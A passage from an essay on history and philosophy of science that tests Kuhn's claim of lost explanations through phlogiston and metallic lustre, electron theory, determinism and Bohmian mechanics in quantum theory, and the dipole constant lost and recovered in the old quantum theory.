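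These successes show that phlogiston was useful for explaining how to make a metal, but they are much weaker evidence that phlogiston makes metals shiny. Phlogiston chemists thought sulphur and charcoal were rich in phlogiston too, so if phlogiston caused lustre and malleability, both should be shiny and malleable. Yet sulphur is a brittle yellow solid, and charcoal is black and crumbles.

A phlogiston chemist could reply that phlogiston produces metallic properties only when combined with the right partner. On Stahl's view, sulphur was phlogiston combined with an acid, while a metal was phlogiston combined with a metallic earth. The reply is fair, because an ingredient can behave differently in different mixtures. But if the only thing that makes an earth metallic is that phlogiston turns it into a metal, the explanation is circular. Phlogiston was also used to explain too much. Some of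 Stahl's followers made it responsible for colour, smell and taste as well as fire, and Lavoisier called it a "veritable Proteus" that changed its form at every instant. His complaint was not unfair, though it was partly rhetorical, since he attributed heat to caloric, a fluid nobody could isolate either.

The equivalent answer in Lavoisier's chemistry, that metals are alike because they contain no oxygen, would fail for the same reason, since sulphur and carbon contain no oxygen either. The new theory tended to describe substances as free of oxygen where the old one described them as rich in phlogiston, so neither description distinguishes metals from other substances. The old answer's one advantage is that a shared ingredient is a much more likely cause of a shared property than a shared absence is.

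The phlogiston answer was respectable by the standards of its day. It explained properties by ingredients, as everyone did, and it rested on reactions that worked reliably. But it names the wrong ingredient by present standards, and it doesn't explain how that ingredient would make anything shine. Kuhn's phrase "an achieved solution" seems too generous, because the answer was more like an outline of a solution with the most important part missing.

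### One tradition or two?

Historians disagree about how deep the change in chemistry went. In his 2012 book *Is Water H2O?*, Chang distinguishes two views of what substances are. Followers of the older view, which he calls "principlism", classified substances by their observable properties and explained those properties by principles. Lavoisier's view, which Chang calls "compositionism", treated substances as assemblies of building blocks. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang agrees with Kuhn that the two sides handled different problems well and judged theories by different standards. If that is right, a principlist could reasonably say that a theory unable to explain the qualities of metals had failed at one of its main tasks, while a compositionist could just as reasonably consider that failure unimportant.

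Klein (2015), in *A Revolution that never happened*, denies that there were two traditions, arguing that by the eighteenth century chemists already treated phlogiston as a building block. Stahl classed most metals as compounds and put phlogiston on the same level as calx, an ordinary laboratory material. In 1718 Étienne François Geoffroy included phlogiston in his table of affinities, which showed which substances displace others from their compounds. Torbern Bergman later measured how much phlogiston different metals were supposed to contain. Lavoisier, for his part, thought that the oxygen in acids caused their taste. The phlogiston classification and Lavoisier's are near mirror images, because exchanging two groups of substances between "simple" and "compound" turns one into the other.

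Boantza and Gal offer a third view in *The 'absolute existence' of phlogiston*. They conclude that phlogiston's last defenders were protecting a chemistry based on close acquaintance with particular substances, including their colours and smells, against one that treated weighing as the final test and chemistry as part of physics. By the 1790s these defenders had conceded much of Lavoisier's case, but they still insisted that phlogiston existed. Priestley argued that something must leave iron when it is heated with a burning lens, because it gives off a strong smell. Kirwan took red vapours as a sign of phlogiston, while Lavoisier's ally Claude-Louis Berthollet saw nothing in them that showed it existed.

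This attachment to qualities sometimes misled phlogiston chemists. Priestley refused to believe that red rust and the black "finery cinder" produced by passing steam over hot iron could both be iron combined with oxygen, because they looked so different. Antoine François de Fourcroy, another of Lavoisier's allies, said that the iron in the cinder was only partially oxygenated, and he was essentially right.

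Klein seems to have the stronger argument about building blocks, and Lavoisier's theory of acids is hard to fit into Chang's division. But even if she is right, there was still a loss, because a field can stop explaining something without changing its whole view of matter, and here a reclassification was enough. Boantza and Gal provide good evidence that chemists at the time felt they were losing something. But what those chemists missed was much broader than Kuhn's example, and Priestley in particular often argued from how much metals differ from their calxes. The lost explanation of why metals are alike is a neat illustration, but it may not have been the loss that mattered most to the chemists who defended phlogiston.

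### A first paradigm or a later one?

Another objection is that chemists did lose something, but the loss does not support Kuhn. Verronen (1992), in *A Weakness in Kuhn's Regal Argument*, doubted that phlogiston theory was mature science. If it was not, Lavoisier gave chemistry its first paradigm, and the loss occurred as chemists left natural philosophy behind. We could then learn nothing from it about what happens when one mature paradigm replaces another. Verronen made the same objection to Kuhn's gravity example, because he did not count Descartes's physics as mature science either.

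Vihalemm (2000), in *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory*, agrees that chemistry does not support Kuhn, but for a different reason. He thinks phlogiston theory was the first paradigm of chemistry. Stahl had given chemists a general scheme of reversible reactions, with which they could take metals apart and put them together again. Lavoisier continued this work with more accurate measurements. Chemists dropped phlogiston as a "principle", but Vihalemm regards that as a leftover from pre-scientific chemistry, so in his view they lost no real scientific achievement.

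The two kinds of phlogiston probably don't separate so cleanly. Vihalemm himself describes the phlogiston paradigm as explaining the properties of substances by the elements in them, and identifying those elements by the properties they cause. Kuhn says this kind of explanation was lost, so the lost explanation was part of the paradigm and not a leftover. Verronen's argument has a different weakness. A Kuhn loss requires only an older framework that contained the question or explanation, whether or not the science was mature.

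Chemistry therefore does seem to be a case of Kuhn loss, of both a question and a modest answer. The objection still limits what we can infer, because Kuhn's two favourite examples come from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and both involve the loss of a qualitative explanation. They are poor evidence that a mature, heavily mathematical science loses answers in the same way.

### How electrons brought an answer back

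Physicists found a new resemblance among metals while chemists were not asking about the old ones. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz reported that metals which conduct heat well also conduct electricity well, in roughly the same proportion. Ludvig Lorenz later found that this proportion grows with temperature. If κ is the thermal conductivity of a metal, σ its electrical conductivity and T its absolute temperature, then

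L = κ/(σT)

is roughly the same for all metals. L is now called the Lorenz number.

Copper at room temperature (293 K) has a thermal conductivity of about 400 watts per metre per kelvin and an electrical conductivity of about 6.0 × 10⁷ siemens per metre, so its Lorenz number is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ watt-ohms per kelvin squared. Lead conducts both heat and electricity less than a tenth as well as copper, yet its Lorenz number is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Iron's is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, and tungsten's is higher, at about 3.1 × 10⁻⁸.

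In 1900, three years after J. J. Thomson identified the electron, Paul Drude proposed an explanation. He supposed that some of the electrons in a metal are free to move about like the molecules of a gas. They carry both charge and heat, which is why the two conductivities go together. Suppose there are n free electrons per unit volume, each with mass m and charge e, travelling for an average time τ between collisions. In the textbook form of his model,

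σ = ne²τ/m and κ = ⅓c⟨v²⟩τ,

where c is the heat capacity of the electrons per unit volume and ⟨v²⟩ is their mean square speed. Dividing κ by σ removes τ, the quantity that varies most awkwardly from metal to metal. An ordinary gas has c = (3/2)nk and m⟨v²⟩ = 3kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Substituting these gives

L = (3/2)(k/e)² ≈ 1.11 × 10⁻⁸.

This is the same for every metal, as it should be, but it is only about half the measured value. Drude's own result looked much better because he made a factor-of-two error in the electrical conductivity.

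Arnold Sommerfeld corrected the model in the late 1920s with the new quantum mechanics. No two electrons can occupy the same state, so most of them have no free state nearby to move into and cannot take up heat. Only a small fraction, those with the highest energies, can do so, and they move much faster than Drude had supposed. At room temperature Drude's heat capacity was roughly a hundred times too large and his mean square speed roughly a hundred times too small. In the ratio, the two errors almost cancel. Sommerfeld's result is

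L = (π²/3)(k/e)² ≈ 2.44 × 10⁻⁸,

which is within about 10 per cent of the measured values for copper, iron and lead. Tungsten shows that the agreement is not exact. Drude's case is also a warning, since his answer came within a factor of two of the truth with two of its ingredients badly wrong.

Free electrons also explain the resemblances that interested Stahl's followers. When light falls on a metal, the free electrons move in response and reflect most of it, so the surface shines. These electrons hold the whole metal together without tying each atom to particular neighbours, so layers of atoms can slide past one another under a hammer without the metal breaking.

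Sulphur is a problem here as well, because it also contains electrons. Saying that metals have electrons would therefore be no better than saying that they have phlogiston. Felix Bloch and Alan Wilson resolved this around 1930 by working out which energies electrons can have in a regular array of atoms. The allowed energies form bands. In a metal, the highest occupied band is only partly full or overlaps an empty one, so electrons can easily move into new states. In an insulator such as sulphur, the occupied bands are full and a wide gap separates them from the next. Phlogiston chemistry lacked this explanation of which substances should be metallic and why.

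Both the question and an answer came back, and the new answer is far better than the old one. Kuhn was right that the loss was not permanent. It is harder to show that the loss held chemistry back much. Nineteenth-century chemists had neither the electron nor quantum mechanics, so they probably would not have made much progress by continuing to ask why metals are alike. Chang is more concerned about such losses in his argument for maintaining rival systems, to which the philosopher Martin Kusch has replied.

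### Did phlogiston anticipate electrons or energy?

Some chemists have gone further and claimed that phlogiston theory described something real under another name. In the 1860s Alexander Crum Brown wrote that there could be "no doubt" that earlier chemists had meant potential energy by phlogiston. Other writers have compared phlogiston to electrons, because a metal gives up electrons when it turns into a calx and regains them in smelting.

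Phlogiston is only partly comparable to energy. Burning does release stored energy, and Lavoisier was wrong to think that the heat of a fire is caloric released from oxygen gas. Chang notes that gunpowder was a problem for Lavoisier's theory, because it burns without surrounding air and the oxygen inside it is part of a solid. But phlogiston was supposed to be in the fuel, whereas the energy released by burning belongs to the fuel and oxygen together, since it depends on how they combine. Stored energy also doesn't explain why metals shine, because sulphur burns well too and has no metallic shine.

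Electrons fit phlogiston's role in lustre better than its role in burning. When a metal turns into a calx, its electrons move towards the oxygen and stay in the calx rather than escaping into the air, so a calx is not a metal minus its electrons. When charcoal burns, the carbon and oxygen mostly share electrons.

Phlogiston therefore cannot be both energy and electrons, and neither one explains everything that Stahl's followers used phlogiston to explain. They were right about one connection, though. Metal atoms hold their outermost electrons loosely, which helps explain both why most metals combine readily with oxygen and why they shine and conduct. Chemists who thought a metal loses its lustre because it gives something up were closer to the truth than one would expect.

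That does not make phlogiston an early theory of electrons. Allchin, who is sympathetic to phlogiston and has used it to teach chemistry in schools, says that such links are thematic, not historical. Drude started from Thomson's electron and the theory of gases, and did not draw on Stahl's work.

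## Determinism and pictures in quantum mechanics: judging a disputed loss

Quantum mechanics, unlike gravity and phlogiston, lets us look for a loss in a mature, heavily mathematical science. Between 1925 and 1932, most of the physicists who built it gave up two things earlier physicists had demanded of a good theory. The first was a picture in space and time, in which every part of a process has a location at each moment and follows a continuous path. The second was determinism, the principle that every event has a sufficient cause, so that the complete state of things now fixes what happens next.

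Quantum mechanics in its usual form gives up determinism. Half of any sample of radium decays in about 1,600 years, but one atom may decay this afternoon and its neighbour in ten thousand years. According to the theory, the two atoms are exactly alike until one decays, and nothing makes it decay at that moment. The theory also gives up any picture of an electron's path. An electron leaves a source and makes a dot on a screen, but it has no definite position in between.

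A theory can be deterministic or picturable without being both. A particle that jumped at random would have a position at every moment, so we could picture it, but its jumps would have no sufficient cause. Schrödinger's equation determines exactly how a quantum wave changes, but the wave for two particles depends on six coordinates, so nobody can picture it as a wave in ordinary three-dimensional space.

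### How physicists gave up paths and causes

In Niels Bohr's 1913 model, electrons circled the nucleus in fixed orbits. Werner Heisenberg dropped the orbits in a 1925 paper. He argued that nobody could observe an electron's position in its orbit or the time it took to go round, whereas physicists could measure the frequency and brightness of the light an atom gives off. He thought it reasonable to hope that the orbits would be observed later only if the rules for calculating with them worked consistently, and they failed for almost everything more complicated than hydrogen.

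A charge on an orbit should emit light at the frequency of its revolution and at multiples of it. Real atoms emit light at frequencies that depend on two energy levels, ν = (E_n − E_m)/h, where h is Planck's constant. Heisenberg therefore replaced the electron's position with a table of numbers, with an entry for each pair of levels. Unlike with ordinary numbers, the order in which such tables are multiplied can change the result. If Q is the table for position and P the one for momentum, PQ − QP = ħ/i, where ħ is h/2π and i is the square root of −1.

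The failure of the orbits was a much better reason to drop the question than the appeal to what we can observe. That appeal is a weak reason to drop a question, since physicists had made good use of atoms long before anyone could detect one.

Erwin Schrödinger wrote in 1926 that Heisenberg's method repelled him, partly because he could not visualise it. His own wave mechanics gave the same results and at first seemed to restore a picture of the atom, with the electron as a real wave spread around the nucleus. By 1935 he was using radioactive decay to show what was wrong with this picture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics* recounts. The wave of the emitted particle spreads out as a sphere and reaches every part of a surrounding screen at once, yet the screen lights up at a single spot.

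In 1926, while studying collisions, Max Born concluded that the wave gives only the probability of each outcome. In modern form, the probability density for finding a particle at x is |ψ(x)|², where ψ is the wave function. Born was inclined to give up determinism for atoms, but he admitted that physics alone could not settle the matter. He had also explored the idea that the wave guides the electrons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heisenberg strongly disliked this idea and Born soon dropped it. Louis de Broglie turned it into a proper theory and presented it at the Solvay conference in Brussels in 1927, but he answered an objection from Wolfgang Pauli badly and gave up the theory as well.

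Bohr, meanwhile, treated the lack of a picture as a matter of principle. He held that the particle and wave pictures are complementary, so that physicists can make one more precise only by making the other less so, and that no single model can replace them. His and Heisenberg's views later became known together as the Copenhagen interpretation. The historian Olival Freire, quoted in Oldofredi's *Pilot-Wave Theory* (2025), says that the founders were attached to the revolutionary character of their theory and unsympathetic to attempts to restore causality or pictures.

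### Von Neumann's proof and its flaw

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what many people took to be a proof that determinism could not return. The proof concerned "hidden variables", extra facts about a system that would fix the results quantum mechanics leaves to chance. If such facts exist, a large collection of atoms with the same wave function is really a mixture of smaller groups, and within each group every measurement has a definite result. Von Neumann assumed that averages add up within each group,

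⟨A + B⟩ = ⟨A⟩ + ⟨B⟩,

even when A and B are quantities that nobody can measure together. From this and three other assumptions he proved that no such groups can exist.

Electron spin shows how much depends on this assumption. In suitable units, a measurement of spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let A be the spin along one axis and B the spin along another at right angles to it. In quantum mechanics, A + B is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring it gives √2 or −√2. In a group where every result is definite, the average of a quantity is its value. Von Neumann's assumption would then require two numbers, each +1 or −1, to add up to √2 or −√2, which is impossible.

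But the values need not add up. To measure the diagonal spin, a physicist has to turn the magnet to a new angle and do a separate experiment. Quantum mechanics requires averages to add up over the whole collection, but they can do so without adding up in each group. Grete Hermann, a German philosopher trained in mathematics, made this objection in 1935, but it had almost no effect. John Bell, a physicist from Northern Ireland who did not know of her work, made it again in 1966.

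Some philosophers think that Hermann and Bell misread the proof. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that von Neumann never claimed to exclude all hidden variables, only those that fit the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, side with Hermann and Bell, and point out that dropping the faulty assumption for the smaller groups leaves that framework intact. Dieks is right that von Neumann's introduction is cautious, but von Neumann also wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" before a non-statistical description could be possible, which is too strong on any reading.

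Many physicists accepted the strong version. In 1949 Born still assured readers that no concealed parameters could make the theory deterministic. The founders had mostly given up determinism by 1927, so the proof can't be what first persuaded them, but it gave everyone else a reason not to reopen the question.

### Bohm's theory

David Bohm, an American physicist, rediscovered de Broglie's idea and developed it fully. In *A Suggested Interpretation of the Quantum Theory in Terms of "Hidden" Variables*, Bohm (1952) complained that the usual view made physicists give up even trying to conceive what determines the behaviour of a single system, "without providing adequate proof that such a renunciation is necessary".

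In his theory an electron is a particle that always has a position, and the wave function is a real field that guides it. The wave obeys Schrödinger's equation as usual. For particles at positions Q₁, …, Q_N, the theory adds the guiding equation

dQ_k/dt = (ħ/m_k) Im[ψ*∇_kψ / ψ*ψ],

with the right-hand side taken at the actual positions of all the particles. Here m_k is the mass of particle k, ∇_k is the rate of change of ψ as that particle's position varies, ψ* is the complex conjugate of ψ, and Im means the imaginary part. For a single particle without spin, we can write ψ = Re^(iS/ħ), where R is the height of the wave and S/ħ its phase. The equation then becomes v = ∇S/m, so the particle moves in the direction in which the phase increases fastest.

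The wave function and the positions at one moment fix everything afterwards, so the theory is deterministic. Chance comes in because nobody knows the exact starting positions. If these are distributed according to |ψ|² at the start, the two equations keep them distributed that way, so the theory gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. The two radium atoms do differ in the exact positions of their particles, and this difference determines when each one decays. But nobody can use it to predict the decay. Tumulka (2017) explains in *Bohmian Mechanics* that people in a world governed by these laws could never find out a particle's position more precisely than |ψ|² allows without disturbing it.

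The theory's best-known application is to electrons sent one at a time towards a barrier with two slits. The dots on the screen behind it gradually form bright and dark stripes. Some places that electrons reach when one slit is open receive none when both are open, which is odd if each electron goes through only one slit.

In Bohm's theory the electron goes through only one slit, but its wave goes through both. Behind the barrier the two parts of the wave overlap, so ψ = ψ₁ + ψ₂, and the electron's velocity depends on both parts, including the one from the slit it did not go through. The paths bend towards places where the two parts reinforce each other, and none ends where they cancel. Closing a slit removes one part of the wave, which changes the paths.

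We can even work out which slit an electron used. Let y be the distance from the line midway between two identical slits. The sideways velocity is

v_y = (ħ/m) Im[(∂ψ/∂y)/ψ].

If the whole set-up is symmetrical, ψ has the same value at y and −y, so ∂ψ/∂y is zero on the midline and no path can cross it. An electron that lands in the upper half of the screen must therefore have come through the upper slit. On Bohr's view, it is meaningless to ask which slit the electron used if nobody checked.

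In 2011 a team used many very gentle measurements on photons to reconstruct their average paths through two slits, which resemble the paths in Bohm's theory. The result does not favour his theory over its rivals, because ordinary quantum mechanics predicts the same averages.

### The price of determinism

The guiding equation makes each particle's velocity depend on where the others are at the same instant, however far away. Bell wondered whether every hidden-variable theory must have this feature, and in 1964 he found that it must.

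A later version of his argument is easy to follow. Two particles fly apart to different laboratories. A physicist in one laboratory measures either A₁ or A₂, a physicist in the other measures either B₁ or B₂, and every result is +1 or −1. Suppose that each particle carries instructions that fix its result for either measurement, whatever the other physicist does. Then for every pair of particles

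A₁(B₁ − B₂) + A₂(B₁ + B₂) = 2 or −2,

because B₁ and B₂ are either equal or opposite, which makes one bracket zero and the other 2 or −2. The average over many pairs,

S = ⟨A₁B₁⟩ − ⟨A₁B₂⟩ + ⟨A₂B₁⟩ + ⟨A₂B₂⟩,

therefore cannot be greater than 2 or less than −2.

Quantum mechanics breaks this limit. If physicists prepare two electrons so that their spins are always opposite, the average product of the results is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions they measure. If A₁ is at 0°, A₂ at 90°, B₁ at 45° and B₂ at 135°, each of the four terms contributes −1/√2, so the size of S is 2√2, about 2.83. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* reports that experiments since the 1970s have nearly always agreed with quantum mechanics, and that experiments in 2015 closed the two main loopholes.

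These results rule out local instructions but not Bohm's theory, which also predicts 2√2. Tumulka argues that influences at a distance are not a particular drawback of Bohm's theory, because every theory that agrees with the experiments must have them. That claim is too strong as stated, because the argument applies only if each measurement has a single result. In the many-worlds interpretation, none does, because every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe.

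Bohm's theory also has a drawback of its own. In relativity, "at the same instant" has no unique meaning for distant places, so the relativistic versions of the theory that physicists have developed add a preferred way of slicing spacetime into moments. No experiment can reveal which slicing is right, so the preferred slicing is uncomfortably like the state of absolute rest that physicists gave up along with the ether. Tumulka replies that physicists could remove the ether and keep their equations, whereas Bohm's equations do not work without the slicing.

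### Could Bohm's theory have won?

*Quantum Mechanics*, a 1994 book by the philosopher of physics James Cushing, argues that Bohr's view won largely by historical accident. Bohr's theory and de Broglie's make the same predictions, so experiments cannot have decided between them. Bohr's came first, and a confident and well-connected group supported it. If de Broglie had been able to answer Pauli in 1927, physicists might have adopted his theory and later seen no need for Bohr's. Bohm gave this argument some support by showing that de Broglie could have met the objections if he had applied his theory to the measuring apparatus as well as to the particle. But loyalty to Copenhagen does not fully explain the resistance to Bohm's theory, because Einstein, who wanted a more complete theory as much as anyone, thought Bohm's solution was too easy.

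Cushing also argued that physicists should have chosen Bohm's theory by Heinz Post's rule that a new theory must account for the well-confirmed part of the old one. As Hartmann reports, the philosopher Arthur Fine rejected this claim with an example from Einstein, a ball that bounces back and forth between two walls. If the walls are a distance L apart and the ball has a definite energy E, its wave function is

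ψ = sin(nπx/L) e^(−iEt/ħ),

where n is a whole number. The phase is the same everywhere between the walls, so ∇S = 0 and the guiding equation gives a velocity of zero. A classical ball with this energy would be moving at √(2E/m), but Bohm's ball just sits there. Bohm had accepted the same result for an electron in the simplest states of an atom, which he described as standing still wherever it happens to be.

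A supporter of Bohm can reply that no real ball has one exact energy. A real ball's wave function combines a huge number of energies into a compact packet that travels back and forth, and the ball moves with it. Fine allows that Bohm's theory recovers what we should expect to observe under well-defined conditions, which he thinks the standard Copenhagen version fails to do. His objection is therefore a good answer to Cushing's use of Post's rule, but it gives no reason to prefer Copenhagen and doesn't affect the argument about historical accident.

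Post believed that quantum mechanics was the only theory in three hundred years to break his rule, because it does not strictly reduce to classical mechanics where classical mechanics works. He blamed this on the theory's incompleteness and concluded that physicists should not accept it, or at least not as the successor to classical mechanics. This defense is suspicious, since it could be used to dismiss any counterexample as a defective theory. Still, a leading opponent of Kuhn losses thought that quantum mechanics had left something out.

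### What physicists think now

Physicists have not agreed since. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025) reports a survey by the journal *Nature* of more than 1,100 researchers, mainly physicists. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a larger poll that *Physics Magazine* ran in summer 2025. *Has Anything Changed* (2025) gives figures from a 1997 workshop, and *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) gives figures from a 2016 poll of physicists at eight universities.

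| Poll | Respondents | Copenhagen | Many worlds | Bohm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, 1997 | 48 | 27% | 17% | 8% |
| Eight universities, 2016 | 149 | 39% | 6% | 2% |
| *Nature*, 2025 | over 1,100 | 36% | 15% | 7% |
| *Physics Magazine*, 2025 | 1,675 | 36% | 11% | 6% |

None of these polls used a random sample, so the small differences mean little. Of the three interpretations in the table, only Bohm's meets both of the old demands. Many worlds is also deterministic, because its wave function never changes at random. Together, these two deterministic theories were chosen by roughly a fifth of the respondents in 2025. In the *Nature* survey, only 24 per cent thought that their favourite interpretation was actually correct.

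### Is it a Kuhn loss?

Both demands were legitimate, as Schrödinger's and Einstein's objections show. An answer that physicists lost is much harder to find. By 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had established that radioactive atoms decay according to N = N₀e^(−λt), where N₀ is the number of atoms at the start, N is the number left after time t, and λ is a constant for each substance. Under this law, an atom's chance of decaying in the next second does not depend on its age. Nobody found a cause that would explain why one atom decays before another. Classical physics therefore had a standard of explanation but no account of radioactive decay to lose. Quantum mechanics supplied the first good account in 1928, when George Gamow, and independently Ronald Gurney and Edward Condon, used it to explain why some nuclei last billions of years and others a fraction of a second.

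Electron orbits come closer to being a lost answer, since Bohr's orbits gave the right spectrum for hydrogen. But quantum mechanics gives that spectrum too, and it works for helium, where the orbits had failed. The theory of orbits had also lost a result about how gases respond to electric fields, and quantum mechanics restored it.

There is a better case for a lost question. Heisenberg and Born showed that physicists could do without paths and causes, but neither they nor von Neumann showed that asking about them was a mistake. Bell's theorem and the experiments did dissolve part of the question. If measurements have single results, looking for purely local causes that fix them all in advance is a mistake. The broader question of whether anything fixes them is still a good one. Few physicists worked on it between about 1930 and 1952, and since then it has mostly belonged to a small specialty,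 the foundations of quantum mechanics. In the *Nature* survey, only 20 per cent of the respondents who had done research in foundations or philosophy favoured Copenhagen. The question of determinism was therefore lost for about two decades and then moved to this specialty.

The verdict on pictures is less clear, because physicists disagree about whether there is anything to picture. Nobody denies that one radium atom decays before another, but when *Nature* asked whether an unobserved electron passes through both slits, 48 per cent of respondents said the question was meaningless. If they are right, the question of the electron's path is dissolved. Bohm's theory is a good reason to doubt that they are, because it gives the question a clear meaning and an answer.

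The neglect of hidden variables may also have delayed Bell's theorem, now basic to the study of entangled particles, by more than thirty years. Bell arrived at the theorem by studying Bohm's theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that physicists could have recognised the result soon after the 1920s, because the mathematics is short and simple. It is hard to be sure that the neglect caused the delay, since Schrödinger came close to a similar argument in 1935 without Bohm's theory.

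## How lost answers come back: a measured case from physics

The theory built on Bohr's fixed orbits, now called the old quantum theory, lasted only from 1913 to 1925. In it, electrons and molecules obey Newton's laws but can move only in certain ways. Midwinter and Janssen describe in detail how physicists using it lost a classical result about gases in electric fields. The result was a number, so we can trace how it disappeared and came back. The case also tests Kuhn's later view that a new theory keeps nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems.

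### Where the one third comes from

In a molecule of hydrogen chloride, the hydrogen end is slightly positive and the chlorine end slightly negative. The molecule's dipole moment, μ, is the size of these charges multiplied by the distance between them. An electric field tends to line the molecules up, while heat keeps knocking them out of line. The field also pulls the charges in each molecule a little further apart. The electric susceptibility of a gas, χ, measures how strongly it responds. Peter Debye gave a formula for it in 1912, adapting one that Paul Langevin had published for magnetism in 1905:

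χ = N(α + Cμ²/kT), with C = 1/3.

Here N is the number of molecules per unit volume, α accounts for the stretching of each molecule, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.

To see why C is 1/3, take a molecule at an angle θ to a field of strength E. Its energy is −μE cos θ, so the chance of finding it at that angle is proportional to e^(μE cos θ/kT). In a weak field this is very nearly 1 + μE cos θ/kT. The molecule contributes μ cos θ along the field, so the average contribution over all directions is

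⟨μ cos θ (1 + μE cos θ/kT)⟩ = (μ²E/kT)⟨cos²θ⟩,

because cos θ is positive as often as it is negative. Now picture an arrow of length 1 with components x, y and z, where z lies along the field and equals cos θ. Since x² + y² + z² = 1 and no direction is special, each square averages 1/3.

This argument depends very little on the details of the molecule, so classical physics gave a reason to expect the same constant for every gas whose molecules have a permanent dipole moment.

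### How the number changed

Wolfgang Pauli recalculated C with the old quantum theory in 1921, treating each molecule as a rotating dumbbell. *Lucy Mensing's Three Most Important Papers* (Janssen, 2024) explains what went wrong. If a molecule has enough energy to rotate fully, its average moment along the field is proportional to 3L_z²/L² − 1, where L is its angular momentum and L_z is the component of L along the field. In classical physics, L_z²/L² averages 1/3 over the whole gas, so these contributions cancel and the response comes entirely from the few molecules that have too little energy to rotate fully and instead swing back and forth.

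In the old quantum theory, L = lħ, where l is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and L_z = mħ, where m runs from −l to l. For l = 1, m can be −1, 0 or 1, so L_z²/L² averages 2/3 and the contributions no longer cancel as they should. The theory also wrongly ruled out l = 0, which left no slow molecules to produce the response in the classical way.

The added contribution depended on using the field's direction as the axis for L_z even before the field was on, when there was no reason to prefer that direction. But without a preferred direction, the contribution would have vanished, and permanent dipoles would have had no effect on the susceptibility.

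Pauli found C = 1.54. Linus Pauling then repeated the calculation with l equal to 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on, because half-integers fitted molecular spectra better. This made C much worse, raising it to 4.57 at high temperatures. Of that, 4.00 comes from the slowest rotation, l = 1/2.

Measuring how a gas's response changes with temperature gives the product Cμ², so a mistake in C produces a mistake in μ. The American physicist John Van Vleck showed the effect on hydrogen chloride in a table he published in 1928, with moments in units of 10⁻¹⁸ electrostatic units:

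| Theory | Year | C | Dipole moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1912 | 1/3 | 1.034 |
| Old quantum theory, whole numbers | 1921 | 1.54 | 0.481 |
| Old quantum theory, half-integers | 1925 | 4.57 | 0.332 |
| Quantum mechanics | 1926 | 1/3 | 1.034 |

If Cμ² is fixed, μ is proportional to 1/√C. The 1921 moment should then be 1.034 × √(0.333/1.54) = 0.481, which matches the 1921 value. The same calculation for 1925, with C = 4.57, gives 0.279 rather than 0.332, because 4.57 is only the high-temperature limit of C. Pauling (1926), in *The Quantum Theory of the Dielectric Constant of Hydrogen Chloride*, used calculated values of C, which varies with temperature, to interpret the measurements. A moment of 0.332 corresponds to an effective C of about 3.2.

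A catalogue entry by Drouin (2012) gives the modern value of the moment as 1.109 in the same units. The classical figure was about 7 per cent too low, while Pauling's was less than a third of the right value.

### Why nobody was alarmed

Pauli reported the new constant calmly. He noted that it now depended on the model of the molecule, whereas the classical value of 1/3 held generally, and he proposed a test. Infrared spectra show how far apart the two nuclei in hydrogen chloride are. The charges at the molecule's two ends should be no further apart than the nuclei, so the classical formula had to be wrong if it implied a greater distance.

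The experimenter C. T. Zahn tried this in 1924. A full electron charge at each nucleus would give a moment of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, 6 times the classical value and 13 times Pauli's. Both theories passed the test easily, so it could not show which was correct.

Some evidence seemed to favour the wrong theory. Pauling's calculation also changed the estimate of α, the stretching term, and his values agreed better than the classical ones with measurements of how the gases refract light. According to Midwinter and Janssen, reliable evidence for C = 1/3 probably appeared only after quantum mechanics had restored it.

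Physicists could have seen the problem from theory alone, because they expected quantum results to approach classical ones at high temperatures. Pauling's C instead moved away from the classical value, rising from about 1.58 at low temperatures to 4.57 at high ones. Van Vleck later made this his best argument against the old calculations. But most physicists interested in atoms were working on spectra, where the theory had its successes. Van Vleck himself had discussed Pauli's paper in a student essay in 1921 and apparently thought little more about it for years.

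### The recovery in 1926

The solution came from work on spectra by Lucy Mensing, who had just finished her doctorate. She applied the new quantum mechanics to the light emitted by rotating molecules, and Pauli then asked her to work with him on the susceptibility of gases. In the new theory, L² is l(l + 1)ħ² instead of l²ħ², and l can be 0. For l = 1, L_z²/L² now averages (2/3)/2 = 1/3. The average is also 1/3 for every larger l, because the squares of m from −l to l add up to l(l + 1)(2l + 1)/3. The contributions of all the rotating states therefore cancel, as they did in classical physics.

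That leaves the molecules with l = 0. Each has an average moment of 2μ²IE/3ħ² along the field, where I is its moment of inertia. At high temperatures they make up a fraction ħ²/2IkT of the gas. Multiplying the two gives μ²E/3kT, so C is 1/3 again.

In his Nobel lecture, *Quantum Mechanics*, Van Vleck (1977) recalls that four sets of researchers, himself included, reported this result almost simultaneously. He had seen an unpublished paper by David Dennison on rotating molecules and realised that it contained what he needed. He went on to prove that the result holds for a broad class of molecules and does not depend on the choice of axis, which restored the generality of the classical answer as well as its numerical value.

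Whether this was a Kuhn loss depends on what we count as the answer. Physicists never stopped asking how gases respond to fields, and they always had some value for C, but they gave up their explanation of why C should be the same for all these gases and did not replace it. That explanation was right by present standards, but by those of 1921 it was well supported in theory and hardly tested. The loss lasted about five years, and its main known harm was a set of wrong dipole moments. It is still an exception to Kuhn's later view, though a small one.

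### Dispersion, where the evidence was there all along

The old quantum theory also lost an answer about dispersion, the way a material bends light of different colours by different amounts. The refractive index usually rises with the frequency of the light, but it falls near the frequencies that the material absorbs. Physicists call this fall anomalous dispersion.

Classical physicists explained anomalous dispersion by treating electrons as if springs held them in place. Light of frequency ν makes an electron with natural frequency ν₀ vibrate with an amplitude proportional to 1/(ν₀² − ν²). The amplitude becomes very large near ν₀ and changes sign there. The electron also absorbs light at ν₀, so the anomaly appears around the same frequency as the absorption.

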